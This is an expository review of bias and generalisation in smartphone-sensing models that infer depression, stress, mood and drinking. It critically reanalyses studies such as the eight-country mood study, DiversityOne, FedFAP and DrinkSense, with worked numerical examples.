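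The remover makes gender harder to guess by adjusting one feature at a time. In the invented example below, five women and five men differ in how many calls they make each week.

| Rank within own gender | Women's calls | Men's calls | New value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The method ranks the women by number of calls and does the same for the men. It then replaces the two values at each rank with their median, which for two values is the midpoint. If a woman who makes 30 calls and a man who makes 18 are each in the middle of their group, both are assigned 24. Afterwards the two genders have identical distributions, and everyone keeps their rank within their own gender. Researchers can also repair the data partially. Moving each value halfway to the median would give the woman 27 and the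 man 21, which preserves more of the original information but leaves some of the difference between the genders.

The remover cut the random forest's accuracy gap between women and men from 15.9 points to 1.7. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 76.8% for women and fell from 87.2% to 78.5% for men, so most of the narrowing came from the model getting worse for men. In a sample of this size, that is about one more woman and three fewer men classified correctly. Park and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points, which they consider acceptable, but weighting their figures by the number of men and women gives a drop of more than three points.

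The correction may also have reduced the number of people the model rated high. A disparate impact of 0.68 and a difference of 26.1 points imply that the model rated about 82% of men and 56% of women high before the correction. The corrected figures imply about 30% of men and 33% of women. These are rough estimates from averages over 100 runs, but if they are right, a clinic that followed up everyone rated low would have had to contact more than twice as many people after the correction.

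Using the remover on new people also requires knowing their gender and the usual range of values for that gender. Each training set had about 17 women, so one woman with unusual values could shift another woman's rank by about six percentiles.

### When matching helps

Matching works best when a feature has the same meaning in two groups but a different usual level. Suppose a depressed younger person unlocks their phone 90 times a day and a healthy one 60 times, while a depressed older person unlocks theirs 50 times and a healthy one 20. A model that uses only the number of unlocks ranks the healthy younger person above the depressed older one, so its AUC is 0.75. The remover gives both depressed people a value of 70 and both healthy people a value of 40, which raises the AUC to 1.0.

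Matching can do harm when one group really has more depression. Suppose six of ten women and two of ten men are depressed, and that every depressed person unlocks their phone 80 times a day and every healthy person 40 times. The number of unlocks separates depressed from healthy people perfectly. After matching, the two highest-ranked people of each gender still have 80 and the four lowest-ranked still have 40. But the people ranked third to sixth, four depressed women and four healthy men, all have 60. The model must now either miss the four women or wrongly flag the four men, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

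Matching does not help when a behaviour has opposite meanings in two groups. In the earlier example, low mobility indicated depression in group A and good health in group B. Half of each group had low mobility, so the distributions already matched and the remover would change nothing. The rule would still be right for 70% of group A and 30% of group B. If group B also moved less overall, the remover would raise its mobility values but keep its members in the same order, so the more mobile half would still be the more depressed half. This correction would therefore not remove the reversals Adler and colleagues reported by income and employment.

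A separate rule for each group could deal with them, but a model would have to learn each rule from that group's data, and 17 women is a very small sample.

### One day of stress in 212 young adults

The participants in *Biased Bots* carried smartphones, wore physiological sensors and reported their stress every hour for 24 hours. The data almost certainly comes from the Couple Mobile Sensing Project at the University of Southern California, which used the same protocol and involved several of the same researchers. Timmons, Baucom and colleagues (2017), in *New Frontiers in Ambulatory Assessment*, describe the procedure for the project's first 40 couples. Both partners came to the laboratory at 10 a.m., and each received a phone, a chest sensor for heart activity and a wrist sensor for sweat and temperature. They then went about their day, spending at least five waking hours together. The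 phone recorded their location every minute and three minutes of sound in every twelve. Every hour, they used it to rate how stressed they had been from 0 to 100. They completed about 90% of these surveys, or roughly 13 each.

The model was a twin neural network, which learns by comparing examples. *A few-shot learning approach with domain adaptation for personalized real-life stress detection* (2022), by largely the same team, describes a network of this kind built on the couples' data. It takes two one-hour samples, one from the new person and one from somebody else, and passes both through identical layers. During training it learns to place the two hours close together if both were stressful or both were calm, and far apart otherwise. Each labelled hour from the new person can be paired with many hours from other people, so a few answers produce many training pairs. A simpler classifier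 then uses the positions of the hours to predict stress. The 2022 version is partially personalised, because its training data included the first 40% of each new couple's day.

Of the 91 features that described each hour in the 2022 version, 73 came from the words people used, ten from their voices and eight from the body sensors. If the 2024 model used similar features, language is one possible source of ethnic bias. Word-counting software built for English could miss much of what a couple said if they spoke Spanish at home. Comparing the errors for couples who did and didn't speak Spanish would test this guess.

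In the 2022 study, matching the distribution of a new couple's data to that of other people's helped very little until the method allowed for differences in how often people were stressed. An ordinary network tested on new couples scored 0.473, slightly worse than guessing, on a measure that averages performance on stressed and calm hours. The twin network scored 0.553, and adding the matching step raised this only to 0.557. The typical couple reported stress in about 30% of hours, but some were almost never stressed and others almost always. When the matching step could select from assumed stress rates of 5%, 50% and 95%, the score rose to 0.607. A wrong assumption about that rate could also make a model overestimate stress in a particular group, as the 2024 model did for Hispanic women.

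### How large the groups were

*Biased Bots* reports in its abstract that performance ranged from poor to good across gender and ethnic groups, but the abstract gives no figures. If the 212 participants had the same mix as the project's 109 couples, about 58 were white, 51 Hispanic, 34 Black, 33 multiracial and 27 Asian. Nearly all the couples were a man and a woman, so about 106 participants were women, roughly 25 of them Hispanic.

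Each person gave about 13 reports, so the 25 Hispanic women supplied about 325 hours of data. But hours from the same person tend to be alike. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between the model's successes and failures within one person's day, each person's 13 hours would be worth about three independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error for the Hispanic women would then be about 11 points either way, compared with 5 if all the hours were independent. The margin of error on the gap between all the women and all the men would be about 7 points.

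Dividing 212 people by gender and five ethnic groups gives ten groups averaging about 21 people. Under the same assumptions, if the model worked equally well for everyone, the best and worst of the ten groups would still typically differ by about 18 points. A range from poor to good is therefore weak evidence of ethnic bias by itself. The gap between women and men is more credible because those groups are larger, provided it was wider than about 7 points. The result for Hispanic women needs to be repeated with more women and more than one day of data from each.

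### Training methods that aim to close the gender gap

Most of the newer correction methods use speech, video or wearable sensors, not phone logs. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) estimates how much a speaker's gender directly affects a model's prediction and subtracts that effect when the model is used. Before correction, one speech model scored 0.775 for men and 0.772 for women on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but its disparate impact was 1.9, meaning it labelled one gender depressed almost twice as often as the other. The researchers report that their method improved fairness and, unlike the disparate impact remover, also improved overall accuracy.

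Models that adapt to each user from a few answers, like the twin network, may need correcting for bias earlier. *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (2025) notes that many methods apply fairness constraints only in the later stages of learning, so bias can enter while the model is first adapting to a new person. Its FairM2S system applies them throughout. The researchers also released a set of smartphone stress recordings labelled with each speaker's gender.

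Another approach keeps the model unchanged but gives men and women different cut-offs. *Toward Mitigating Sex Bias in Pilot Trainees' Stress and Fatigue Modeling* (2024) reports that this significantly reduced bias in models of student pilots and other students. But the study had few participants and used randomly chosen test rows, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. Different cut-offs can correct for one gender scoring higher than the other, but they can't improve the ranking within either gender.

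A useless model can also get good fairness scores. In *Bias Reducing Multitask Learning on Mental Health Prediction*, Zanna, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) predicted hospital workers' anxiety from heart recordings. Their original model was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 49% for guessing, and was biased by age, income, ethnicity and whether people were born in the United States. Their correction reached ideal fairness scores, with a disparate impact of 1 and no difference in error rates, but lowered accuracy. A model that labelled everyone anxious would get the same fairness scores, so researchers need to report accuracy as well.

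### Recent audits and the size of their groups

The 2026 Korean study, the most relevant recent audit of phone data by gender, did not examine ethnicity. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) did, but it used what people said instead of how they used their phones. Models built on numerical summaries of the text did worse for African American and Hispanic participants than for white participants on every measure. Large language models given simple instructions detected depression better than those models and had a smaller gender gap.

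Some groups are too small to measure a model's performance reliably. *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline*, a 2026 study of driving data, included only one man with mild cognitive impairment. The AUC for men was 0.000 because the model ranked him below every healthy man. When the researchers used only the driving data, without demographic details, the AUC rose to 0.667 because the model ranked him above two-thirds of the healthy men. Neither figure shows how well the model works for men in general. Removing gender alone cut the overall AUC from 0.698 to 0.598, because much of the model's apparent skill came from having learned that nearly all the people with impairment were women.

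At the other extreme, *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) tested a language model on 1,799 women and 1,238 men and found AUCs of 0.827 and 0.825 respectively. If about 30% of participants were depressed, the margin of error on the difference is under 4 points, which rules out a large gap in how well the model ranks people within each gender. In a second dataset, with 433 women and 254 men, the AUCs were 0.784 and 0.752. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance. AUCs computed separately for each gender also can't show whether the model is biased when it ranks women against men.

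## Mood in eight countries

To compare countries, a research team has to run the same study in each of them. In *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) did this in eight countries, collecting 329,974 mood reports from 678 students. Models trained in one country did no better than chance on new students, whether those students were in the same country (average AUC 0.51) or another (0.49). Adding some of each student's own reports to the training data raised the average to 0.85 in the same country and about 0.69 in others. Part of that gain may come from recognising the student instead of the mood.

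### Eight universities and one app

The students came from one university in each of eight countries: China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. For four weeks in autumn 2020, an Android app prompted them every 30 to 60 minutes to report what they were doing, where they were, who was with them and how they felt. They rated their mood on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative.

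These models used only ten minutes of phone data, from five minutes before each report to five minutes after, whereas the depression models described earlier used two weeks. The researchers turned each window into 105 features, such as distance travelled, the strength of nearby Wi-Fi signals, screen touches and time spent in each category of app. In the simpler of two tasks, the models had to separate negative and very negative reports from all the others, including neutral ones. The AUC here is based on pairs of reports, one from each group, which may come from the same student or from different students.

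Busso, Bontempelli and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiversityOne* that the project recruited only students because students everywhere have similar routines, which makes countries easier to compare. The participants therefore had the same occupation and differed little in age, with averages ranging from 22.0 in Mongolia to 30.2 in Denmark. The results can't show how a model trained on young Italians would perform on older ones, or how one trained on students would perform on shift workers. They also can't separate the effect of a country from that of its university. The British students, for instance, attended the London School of Economics, which has many international students.

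The protocol varied slightly between countries. The Chinese and Mexican teams recruited through messaging apps instead of university email. Italian students could earn €20 for each fortnight in which they answered at least 85% of the prompts, while Indian students received a certificate. On the first day, 80% of the Indian participants sent sensor data, but by the last day fewer than 25% did. The Indian students gave about 110 mood reports each, and the Italian students about 630.

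The two papers also give different figures for the Indian participants. Meegahapola and colleagues list 39 students, of whom 53%, or about 21, were women. Busso and colleagues list 45, of whom 29%, or about 13, were women. The two sets of figures can't both be right, so anyone checking the Indian results for a gender gap would first have to go back to the raw data.

### Four designs and two versions

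Meegahapola and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the training data.

| Design | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Country-specific | One country | The same country |
| Continent-specific | Denmark, Italy and the UK, or China, India and Mongolia | The same continent |
| Country-agnostic | One country, or seven | A country outside the training data |
| Multi-country | All eight countries | All eight countries |

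They ran each design in two versions. In the population-level version, they trained a random forest on four fifths of the students and tested it on half of the reports from the remaining fifth. In the partially personalised version, they replaced some of the training reports with the other half of the test students' reports, keeping the training set the same size. In a country-specific model, about one training report in eight then came from the test students. They repeated each experiment ten times with different students and averaged the scores.

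### New students at home and abroad

This table shows the AUC for two-class mood in each country.

| Country | Students | New students, model from the same country | New students, model from the other seven | Partially personalised, same country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 41 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Denmark | 24 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| India | 39 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Italy | 240 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
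| Mexico | 20 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Mongolia | 214 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Paraguay | 28 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| UK | 72 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Average | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

For students who were not in the training data, testing the models in another country made almost no difference, because the models were already close to chance in the country where they were trained. Readers nonetheless often take this study as evidence that mood models fail abroad. Testing the model from each of the eight countries in the other seven gives 56 tests, with an average AUC of 0.49. The reported averages for the eight training countries range from 0.46 to 0.55, but the 0.55 for the Chinese model looks like an error, since its seven scores average 0.50.

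Models trained on seven countries were not clearly better at inferring mood in the eighth than models trained on that country's own data. Their scores were higher in four countries, lower in three and the same in Mongolia. Meegahapola and colleagues list Denmark and India among the countries with lower scores, but their own figures show higher scores in both.

The scores for Mexico are unreliable because only 20 Mexican students took part. The British model had an AUC of 0.32 there, which would mean that it tended to rank students' moods backwards, but a few unhappy students with unusual habits could produce such a score. The Mexican model's AUC of 0.62 in Mexico is just as unreliable. Each run tested about four students, and the score varied between runs by about 0.21 either way.

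The pandemic may have made mood harder to infer. Every university except the Chinese one was teaching remotely, so most students were at home most of the time and their location revealed little. The worldwide study with 18,000 participants reported about 70% accuracy for unseen people, but only for weekends. Accuracy can also look high when one mood is much more common than the other, because a model that always guesses the common mood is usually right, although its AUC is only 0.5, the same as chance.

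The low scores within countries fit the results for depression, where models also performed close to chance when trained on one group of students and tested on another at the same university. Students in one country may share habits, but they differ so much that a model trained on some of them could barely predict the mood of the rest.

### Cycling in Denmark, games in Britain

Meegahapola and colleagues also looked for the features that best separated each mood from the others in each country. Students in Denmark cycled more around the time of positive reports, but the difference was fairly small (0.35 standard deviations), and cycling wasn't among the five strongest features for any mood in any other country. The strongest sign of a negative mood in the UK was less time in role-playing games (a difference of 0.53), and in Italy it was more time in news and magazine apps (0.11).

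The Danish result is plausible because cycling is everyday transport in Denmark and mainly exercise in some other places. A model trained there could therefore misjudge a Mongolian student who rarely cycles. But the differences may reflect individuals more than countries. Italy and Mongolia, with more than 200 students each, had no listed difference above 0.19, while Mexico, with 20 students, had one of 0.98, and Denmark, with 24, had one of 0.62. Small samples tend to produce large differences because one or two people can create them. Two happy students who cycle a lot would visibly affect the Danish figures, and a few happy gamers could explain the British result.

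The researchers tested the differences statistically and corrected for the number of tests, but they treated each report as independent. The 10,010 Danish reports came from only 24 people, so the published test statistics greatly understate the uncertainty.

### Knowing the mood or knowing the student

The partially personalised models did far better. Country-specific models scored between 0.78 and 0.98, while models from a single foreign country averaged between 0.66 and 0.73 after the same kind of personalisation. Meegahapola and colleagues conclude that a model trained in another country stays at a disadvantage even after it has been partly personalised.

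A model can get a high AUC in this test without detecting any change in mood. Suppose ten students each have 100 reports in the test data. Two are often unhappy and give 40 negative reports each, while the other eight give five each. A model could identify the two unhappy students, give all their reports the same high score, and give everyone else's reports the same low score. The high score would then go to 80 of the 120 negative reports and only 120 of the 880 others, for an AUC of 0.77. But the model can't tell when a student's mood is better or worse, so an app couldn't use it to decide when to offer help.

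Students are easy to identify from these features. In the GLOBEM work, a simple model could usually identify which student a data point came from. In the eight-country study, Wi-Fi signal strength was among the five most important features of the personalised models in every country, and the networks around a student's desk are a reasonable guide to who the student is.

The way the researchers divided the reports may also have helped the models. They kept the balance of students and moods equal in the training and test halves, but they don't mention dividing the reports by time. If a student reported feeling low at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00, the first and last reports could be in the training data and the middle one in the test data. The student would probably still be in the same room with the same Wi-Fi signals, so a model could copy the answer from half an hour earlier.

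Three checks would show how much of the 0.85 reflects mood. Researchers could score a rule that predicts each student's usual mood without phone data, as repeating the first questionnaire answer gave a baseline for depression. They could compute the AUC separately for each student who reported both kinds of mood, so that knowing who is generally unhappy doesn't raise the score. And they could train on a student's first two weeks and test on the last two, which keeps neighbouring half-hours from being split between the training and test data. If the model still scored around 0.8 within each student on later days, it would be tracking mood, but a score near 0.5 would mean that it had mostly learned who the students were and where they sat.

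Recognition alone doesn't explain why personalised models did better at home than abroad, because a foreign model could recognise a student too. Data from compatriots may become useful once a model also has the student's own data. But the home and foreign tests may not have been equivalent. For a home model, the researchers replaced training reports one for one with reports from the new students. They can't have done the same for an Indian model tested in Italy, because half the reports from a fifth of the Italian students come to about 15,000, more than three times the whole Indian dataset. Meegahapola and colleagues don't describe what they did instead. Comparing these models with ones trained only on each student's own reports would show what other students' data add, whether those students are compatriots or foreigners.

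### Europe and Asia

The personalised models that covered several countries had AUCs of 0.89 for Europe, 0.79 for Asia and 0.83 for all eight countries. When the researchers took an equal number of reports from each country, so that Italy and Mongolia didn't dominate, the AUCs were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.81.

Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that daily life is more alike in Denmark, Italy and the UK than in China, India and Mongolia. Their tests of single-country models are consistent with this. The personalised Italian model scored 0.78 in the UK and 0.76 in Denmark, but no higher than 0.70 in any country outside Europe.

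That explanation is plausible, though the comparison covers only three countries on each continent. The European model also included the British students, whose moods were easier to predict with personalised models (0.91) than those of the Danish (0.83) or Italian (0.82) students. If bad moods were more common at one of the three universities, a model that could identify a student's university would also have had a higher combined score. The gap was smaller for new students (0.58 for Europe and 0.51 for Asia).

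### DiversityOne

The project has since released its data as DiversityOne. According to Busso and colleagues, 18,628 students filled in the first questionnaire, 782 of them signed in to the app, and 666 sent data from it. The phones recorded 26 kinds of sensor data. Researchers have to apply for access, because someone could identify participants by combining the data with other sources. The project also blurred the GPS locations in two ways and gives each institution only one version.

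Other teams are still using this dataset. The *Call for Papers* for D1 @ UbiComp 2026 invited short studies of the data for a workshop in October 2026. *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (2023) applied country-specific, country-agnostic and multi-country designs to 216,000 reports of what 637 of the students in five of the countries were doing. Busso and colleagues cite this paper alongside the mood study as evidence that country-specific models are more accurate than multi-country ones.

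On that basis, they recommend starting with a model for each country or region, which they expect to improve accuracy without full personalisation. The mood results only partly support this. In the personalised version, the country-specific models averaged 0.85, slightly above the multi-country model's 0.83. For new students, from whom the models had no data, the scores were 0.51 and 0.52, so building a separate model for each country would have gained nothing.

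### Adapting a model without new labels

Collecting phone data in a new country is easier than persuading people there to rate their mood twenty times a day. In *M3BAT*, Meegahapola, Hassoune and Gatica-Perez (2024) tried to adapt a model to a new country using only unlabelled data from that country. They trained on students in Italy or Mongolia and tested on new students in the other six countries.

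The method builds on an older technique called domain adversarial training. A neural network first condenses each report's features into a short summary. One part of the network learns from the labelled Italian data to predict mood from this summary. Another part learns to predict from the same summary whether the report came from Italy or, say, India. Training rewards the network for good mood predictions and penalises it when the country is easy to guess, so the summary gradually becomes one that predicts mood but contains little information about the country.

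M3BAT applies different amounts of pressure to different features. Between Italy and India, for example, Wi-Fi and step counts differed by about half a standard deviation on average, while app use and screen activity differed by less than a tenth. The version that worked best for mood split the features into three equal groups by the size of this difference. It applied the most pressure to the group that differed most and little or none to the group that differed least.

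| Mood AUC, average over six new countries | Trained in Italy | Trained in Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Older adversarial method | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| M3BAT, best version | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Extra training on labels from the new country | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The 12-point gain for Italy is the largest in the paper, but it takes the model from just below chance to just above it. A random classifier scored 0.45 and 0.46 in the same tests, rather than the expected 0.50 or so, so differences of a few points may be noise. Italy's score of 0.58 is also the best from three versions that the researchers tried.

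In the last row of the table, the model reached only 0.51 or 0.52 even with mood labels from other students in the new country. Meegahapola and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of mood ratings. When the same networks inferred something more factual, whether a student was alone or with others, labels from the new country raised the Italian model's score from 0.44 to 0.56. The low mood scores also fit the 2022 results, in which data from a country's own students did not help predict their classmates' moods.

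Hiding the country can correct for features whose usual levels differ between two places. Like matching men's and women's values, it can't correct for a feature that means opposite things in the two places. The researchers say they designed the method for differences in the features and did not address changes in meaning.

### Training across borders without pooling the data

*Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) uses DiversityOne to test federated learning, which trains one model on data kept in several places. Each country trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a central server. The server averages the copies, giving more weight to countries with more data, and sends the result back for another round. Mood reports and location traces stay in the country they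 came from, which makes it easier to comply with national privacy laws. The researchers acknowledge that someone could still extract some information from the model updates.

Their system, FedFAP, also handles phones that record different things. A shared part uses only the features available in every country, and a private part, which never leaves its country, uses that country's other features. A final layer combines the two. The researchers left out Italy and Mongolia, the two largest samples, because of missing or corrupted sensor data. The remaining six countries had 167 students and about 55,000 mood reports, a sixth of the original reports.

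The task was to classify reports from students outside the training data as positive, neutral or negative. FedFAP's overall AUC was 0.744. The comparison models were trained on pooled data from all six countries.

| Country | FedFAP | Pooled models |
|---|---|---|
| India, Mexico, Paraguay, UK | 0.78 to 0.88 | Mostly below 0.55 |
| Denmark | About 0.65 | Up to about 0.60 |
| China | About 0.52 | Up to about 0.62 |

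The researchers attribute the Chinese result to missing data. They had removed 17 features for China because more than 80% of the values were absent, which left little data for the private part.

If the scores for the other countries hold up, they would be a large advance. On the same three-class task, the 2022 country-specific models scored between 0.45 and 0.62 for new students in India, Mexico, Paraguay and the UK. But there are reasons for caution. FedFAP used every feature a country had, whereas the pooled models used only the features the countries shared. Its networks also made up to 500 passes through each country's data, compared with 50 for the pooled neural network. Kalpande and colleagues didn't train a model on each country alone with all of its features, so there is no evidence that the other countries' data helped.

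The testing procedure may also have let the model train on students it was later tested on. The researchers divided the students into five parts and held out one part at a time. For one of the rival methods, they describe each country training on all five splits in turn and sending back a single model at the end of the round. A student held out in one split is in the training data for the other four, so by the second round the model has already learned from every student. They don't specify whether FedFAP worked the same way. If it did, its score would tend to rise with the number of rounds, and it rose from 0.57 after five rounds to 0.68 after 20 and 0.74 after 50. But more training can also raise a score without a leak, and the rival method stayed near 0.5. Running the whole federated process five times, each time keeping a different fifth of the students out of every round, would show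 whether a leak had raised FedFAP's score.

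## Drinking among young adults in Switzerland and the United States

Drinking should be easier to infer than mood, because people can count their drinks and a night out changes what a phone records. *DrinkSense* (Santani, Do and colleagues, 2018) classified weekend nights as drinking or not with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, for young Swiss people whose data were not used to train the model. But much of what the model learned may be the patterns in phone data that are typical of an evening out. Neither Santani and colleagues nor the researchers who built similar models for young Americans tested their models on older people or in another country.

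### Weekend nights in Zurich and Lausanne

In autumn 2014, Santani and colleagues followed 241 people aged 16 to 25 in German-speaking Zurich and French-speaking Lausanne. Participants used one Android app to record what they drank between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. on Fridays and Saturdays. A second ran in the background during the same hours and recorded movement, location, nearby Bluetooth devices and Wi-Fi networks, running apps, battery level and whether the screen was on. Any night with at least one alcoholic drink counted as a drinking night.

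The researchers kept 1,011 of the 2,934 nights and dropped the rest, mostly because they lacked sensor data or a drink report. The nights they kept came from 85 men, 74 women and one person of unrecorded gender. Participants reported drinking on 67% of these nights, so the researchers drew samples with equal numbers of drinking and non-drinking nights. They then trained a random forest on data from some participants and tested it on data from others.

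The accelerometer, which measures the phone's movement and tilt, was the most informative sensor and gave 75.8% accuracy by itself. Location gave 68.5%, Wi-Fi 65.2%, Bluetooth 64.2%, screen and app use 61.1% each, and battery data 58.8%. Combining the four best sources raised the accuracy only to 76.6%.

| Average per night | Drinking nights | Other nights |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth devices nearby | 12.3 | 4.0 |
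| Wi-Fi networks nearby | 162 | 59 |
| Places where the person stayed at least five minutes | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Distance travelled | 3.7 km | 1.4 km |
| Share of time with the screen on | 14.4% | 18.3% |

Nights without alcohol are probably underrepresented. The researchers kept a night only if the participant had made at least one entry in the drink forms. In interviews, some participants said they thought the project was an alcohol study and hadn't thought to record water or juice. Someone who never drank alcohol might therefore have contributed few nights or none.

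### Going out and drinking

Participants also reported where they were on 629 of the nights.

| | Drank alcohol | Drank no alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Went out | 365 | 76 |
| Stayed at home | 84 | 104 |

Santani and colleagues point to the 84 nights of drinking at home and the 76 sober nights out as signs that their features capture more than going out. However, a model that labelled every night out as drinking and every night at home as sober would be right about 365 of the 449 drinking nights (81%) and 104 of the 180 sober nights (58%). Its accuracy on a balanced sample would be about 70%, compared with 76.6% for the full model. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the 382 nights without a reported place, but it suggests that sensor data improved accuracy only modestly over knowing whether someone was out.

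Other analyses of the Swiss data have similar findings. *Understanding Heavy Drinking at Night through Smartphone Sensing and Active Human Engagement* defines heavy drinking as at least four drinks in an evening for women and five for men. On heavy-drinking nights, the young adults moved around more and spent time in more crowded places. *Examining the Social Context of Alcohol Drinking in Young Adults* (2021) looks at who people are with when they drink.

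### Gender and the two cities

Men reported drinking alcohol on 72% of their nights and women on 62.5%. Gender alone is a weak predictor, since assuming that men always drank and women never did would give a balanced accuracy of about 55%. Santani and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for men and women, so readers can't tell whether the model was less accurate for one gender.

A model with equal error rates for women and men would still produce different numbers of false alarms and missed drinking nights for each. Based on its published scores, DrinkSense flagged about 80% of drinking nights and about 27% of other nights. At those rates, in every 100 nights, the model would produce about ten false alarms and miss about 13 drinking nights for women, compared with seven or eight false alarms and about 15 missed drinking nights for men.

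DrinkSense, a 2018 Swiss study, maps participants' movements around Zurich and Lausanne but trains and tests on data from both cities together. In their review, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez cite it for finding distinct behaviour in the two cities and for showing that predictions of drinking vary with gender, but the paper contains neither result. They may have meant an earlier paper from the same project, which analysed the participants' survey answers.

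Training the model on data from one city and testing it on data from the other would have been a simple first test of whether it generalizes. The two cities have different languages, but participants in both were young, lived in Switzerland and could legally buy alcohol from the age of 16, so even a good result would have answered only a small part of that question.

### Heavy drinkers in the United States

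Bae, Ferreira and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting drinking episodes in young adults using smartphone-based sensors*, studied Americans aged 21 to 28 with a history of hazardous drinking. They recruited 38 people, including 19 women and 21 emergency-department patients, and analysed data from 30. An app collected sensor data for 28 days. According to *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use, and Tobacco Use*, a systematic review, participants received a text message at 10 a.m. each day asking about the previous day's drinking.

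The model separated non-drinking, drinking and heavy drinking with 96.6% accuracy. People spend most of the month not drinking, so a model that always predicted "not drinking" would also be right most of the time. The much higher accuracy does not by itself show that this model is better than DrinkSense.

A companion paper, *Mobile phone sensors and supervised machine learning to identify alcohol use events* (Bae, Chung and colleagues, 2018), reports only 45 high-risk drinking episodes among the 30 people, or 1.5 each, which left little drinking to learn from. The best model used half-hour windows and a day of earlier data, and correctly classified 90.9% of the high-risk windows. The most informative features were the day and time, changes in activity, screen time, call duration and typing speed.

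The test may also have been too easy. The systematic review reports that the researchers tested on 20% of the data, but doesn't mention them keeping test participants out of the training data. A four-hour evening of heavy drinking produces eight half-hour windows. If the researchers split windows at random, nearly every test window would have had neighbours from the same evening in the training data.

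### Predicting a binge before it starts

An app has to predict drinking, not just detect it, to send a helpful message in time. Bae, Suffoletto and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Mobile Phone Sensors, Machine Learning, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict drinking in 75 emergency-department patients aged 21 to 25 from the Pittsburgh area. All had reported a recent binge, meaning at least four drinks for a woman or five for a man. The sample was 71% women, 53% White, 11% Hispanic and 31% Black, a much larger Black share than in most student studies.

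Over 14 weeks, the best models reached 95% accuracy at weekends when predicting three hours ahead and 94.3% on weekdays when predicting six hours ahead. A model that used only the day of the week reached 60.6%.

Bae and colleagues split the data by row, so the same person could appear in both training and test data. Time of day was the most informative feature, followed by the phone's latitude and longitude. Coordinates can identify someone's home or usual bar, which would help a model recognise people in its training data but would be useless for a new user in Zurich.

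The time of day may also have made some binges easier to identify. For days without drinking, the researchers picked a random time between 6 p.m. and midnight as the start of the "non-drinking event", but 66 of the 122 binges started outside those hours. A model could have learned that an event at 3 p.m. always involved alcohol, which would not help it detect drinking on a real afternoon.

The labels were also skewed towards weekends. The researchers texted each participant about drinking only twice a week, on the days when that person usually drank most. Of the 122 binges, 108 fell between Friday and Sunday, partly because of when the researchers asked. They also discarded days without enough sensor data, which removed 40% of the reported binges and 33% of the non-drinking days.

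### People with other habits

These features fit young adults who drink late, at weekends and in busy places. None of these studies tested the following reasoning about how the models might treat other people.

DrinkSense would probably miss the drinking of a 70-year-old who has half a bottle of wine at home most evenings. The phone would lie on a table, near one or two Wi-Fi networks and hardly any Bluetooth devices, so the data would look like those from a typical sober night. The model also does not cover drinking on a Tuesday or at 6 p.m. The simple going-out rule, which catches 81% of the Swiss drinking nights, would catch only 10% of the drinking nights of someone who drinks at home nine times out of ten.

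Law and custom could cause the same error for young people. An 18-year-old can legally drink in a bar in Lausanne but not in Pittsburgh, where the minimum age is 21. An American of that age may be more likely to drink in a friend's house, with fewer phones and networks nearby. In a city where few people drink but cafés and streets stay busy until midnight, the model would probably make the opposite error and mistake ordinary sociable evenings for drinking.

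Non-drinkers who work nights might be wrongly classified as drinking most often. A nurse or delivery driver working on a Saturday night moves around for hours, visits several places and passes many networks. Santani and colleagues chose weekend nights partly because most people don't have to work the next day, an assumption that fits students and office workers better than shift workers.

The share of flagged nights that are real drinking nights depends on how often people drink, even if their habits are otherwise the same. With the error rates above, about 86% of the nights DrinkSense flagged would be real drinking nights in its own sample, where people drank on 67% of nights. Among people who drink on 10% of weekend nights, only about 25% of the flagged nights would be real. Someone who never drinks would get about two false alarms a month, even if their weekends looked exactly like the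 sober nights in the Swiss data.

*Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (2026) describes a study that supports the worry about direction. In people with alcohol-associated liver disease, stronger craving went with loneliness, stress and less varied movement, whereas drinking among the young Swiss went with more movement. Craving isn't drinking, so the two results don't contradict each other, but an app that offered help only when patients went out could miss the moments when they most needed it.

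### Korean drinkers and older Americans

Killian, Passino and colleagues worked on detecting heavy drinking from phone accelerometers, and wrote in 2019 that existing methods "lack generalizability". Later studies have covered more kinds of people, but each trained and tested its models on its own sample.

For *Week-Ahead Prediction of High-Risk Drinking Episodes Among Young Adults Using Wearable Biosignals* (2026), Kwak, Lee and colleagues enrolled 209 South Koreans aged 19 to 29, aiming for equal numbers of men and women, and analysed data from 206 of them. Participants wore Fitbits for four weeks and completed a weekly drinking questionnaire. The best model used heart rate, steps, sleep and earlier answers about mood and personality to predict high-risk drinking in the following week, with an AUC of 0.68 for new participants.

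The Korean label depends on gender. A questionnaire score of 15 counts as high-risk for a woman, whose cut-off is 10, but not for a man, whose cut-off is 20. A model that isn't given someone's gender can therefore assign the wrong label even if it estimates the score correctly. Kwak and colleagues say the method needs testing on other samples before anyone uses it for early warnings.

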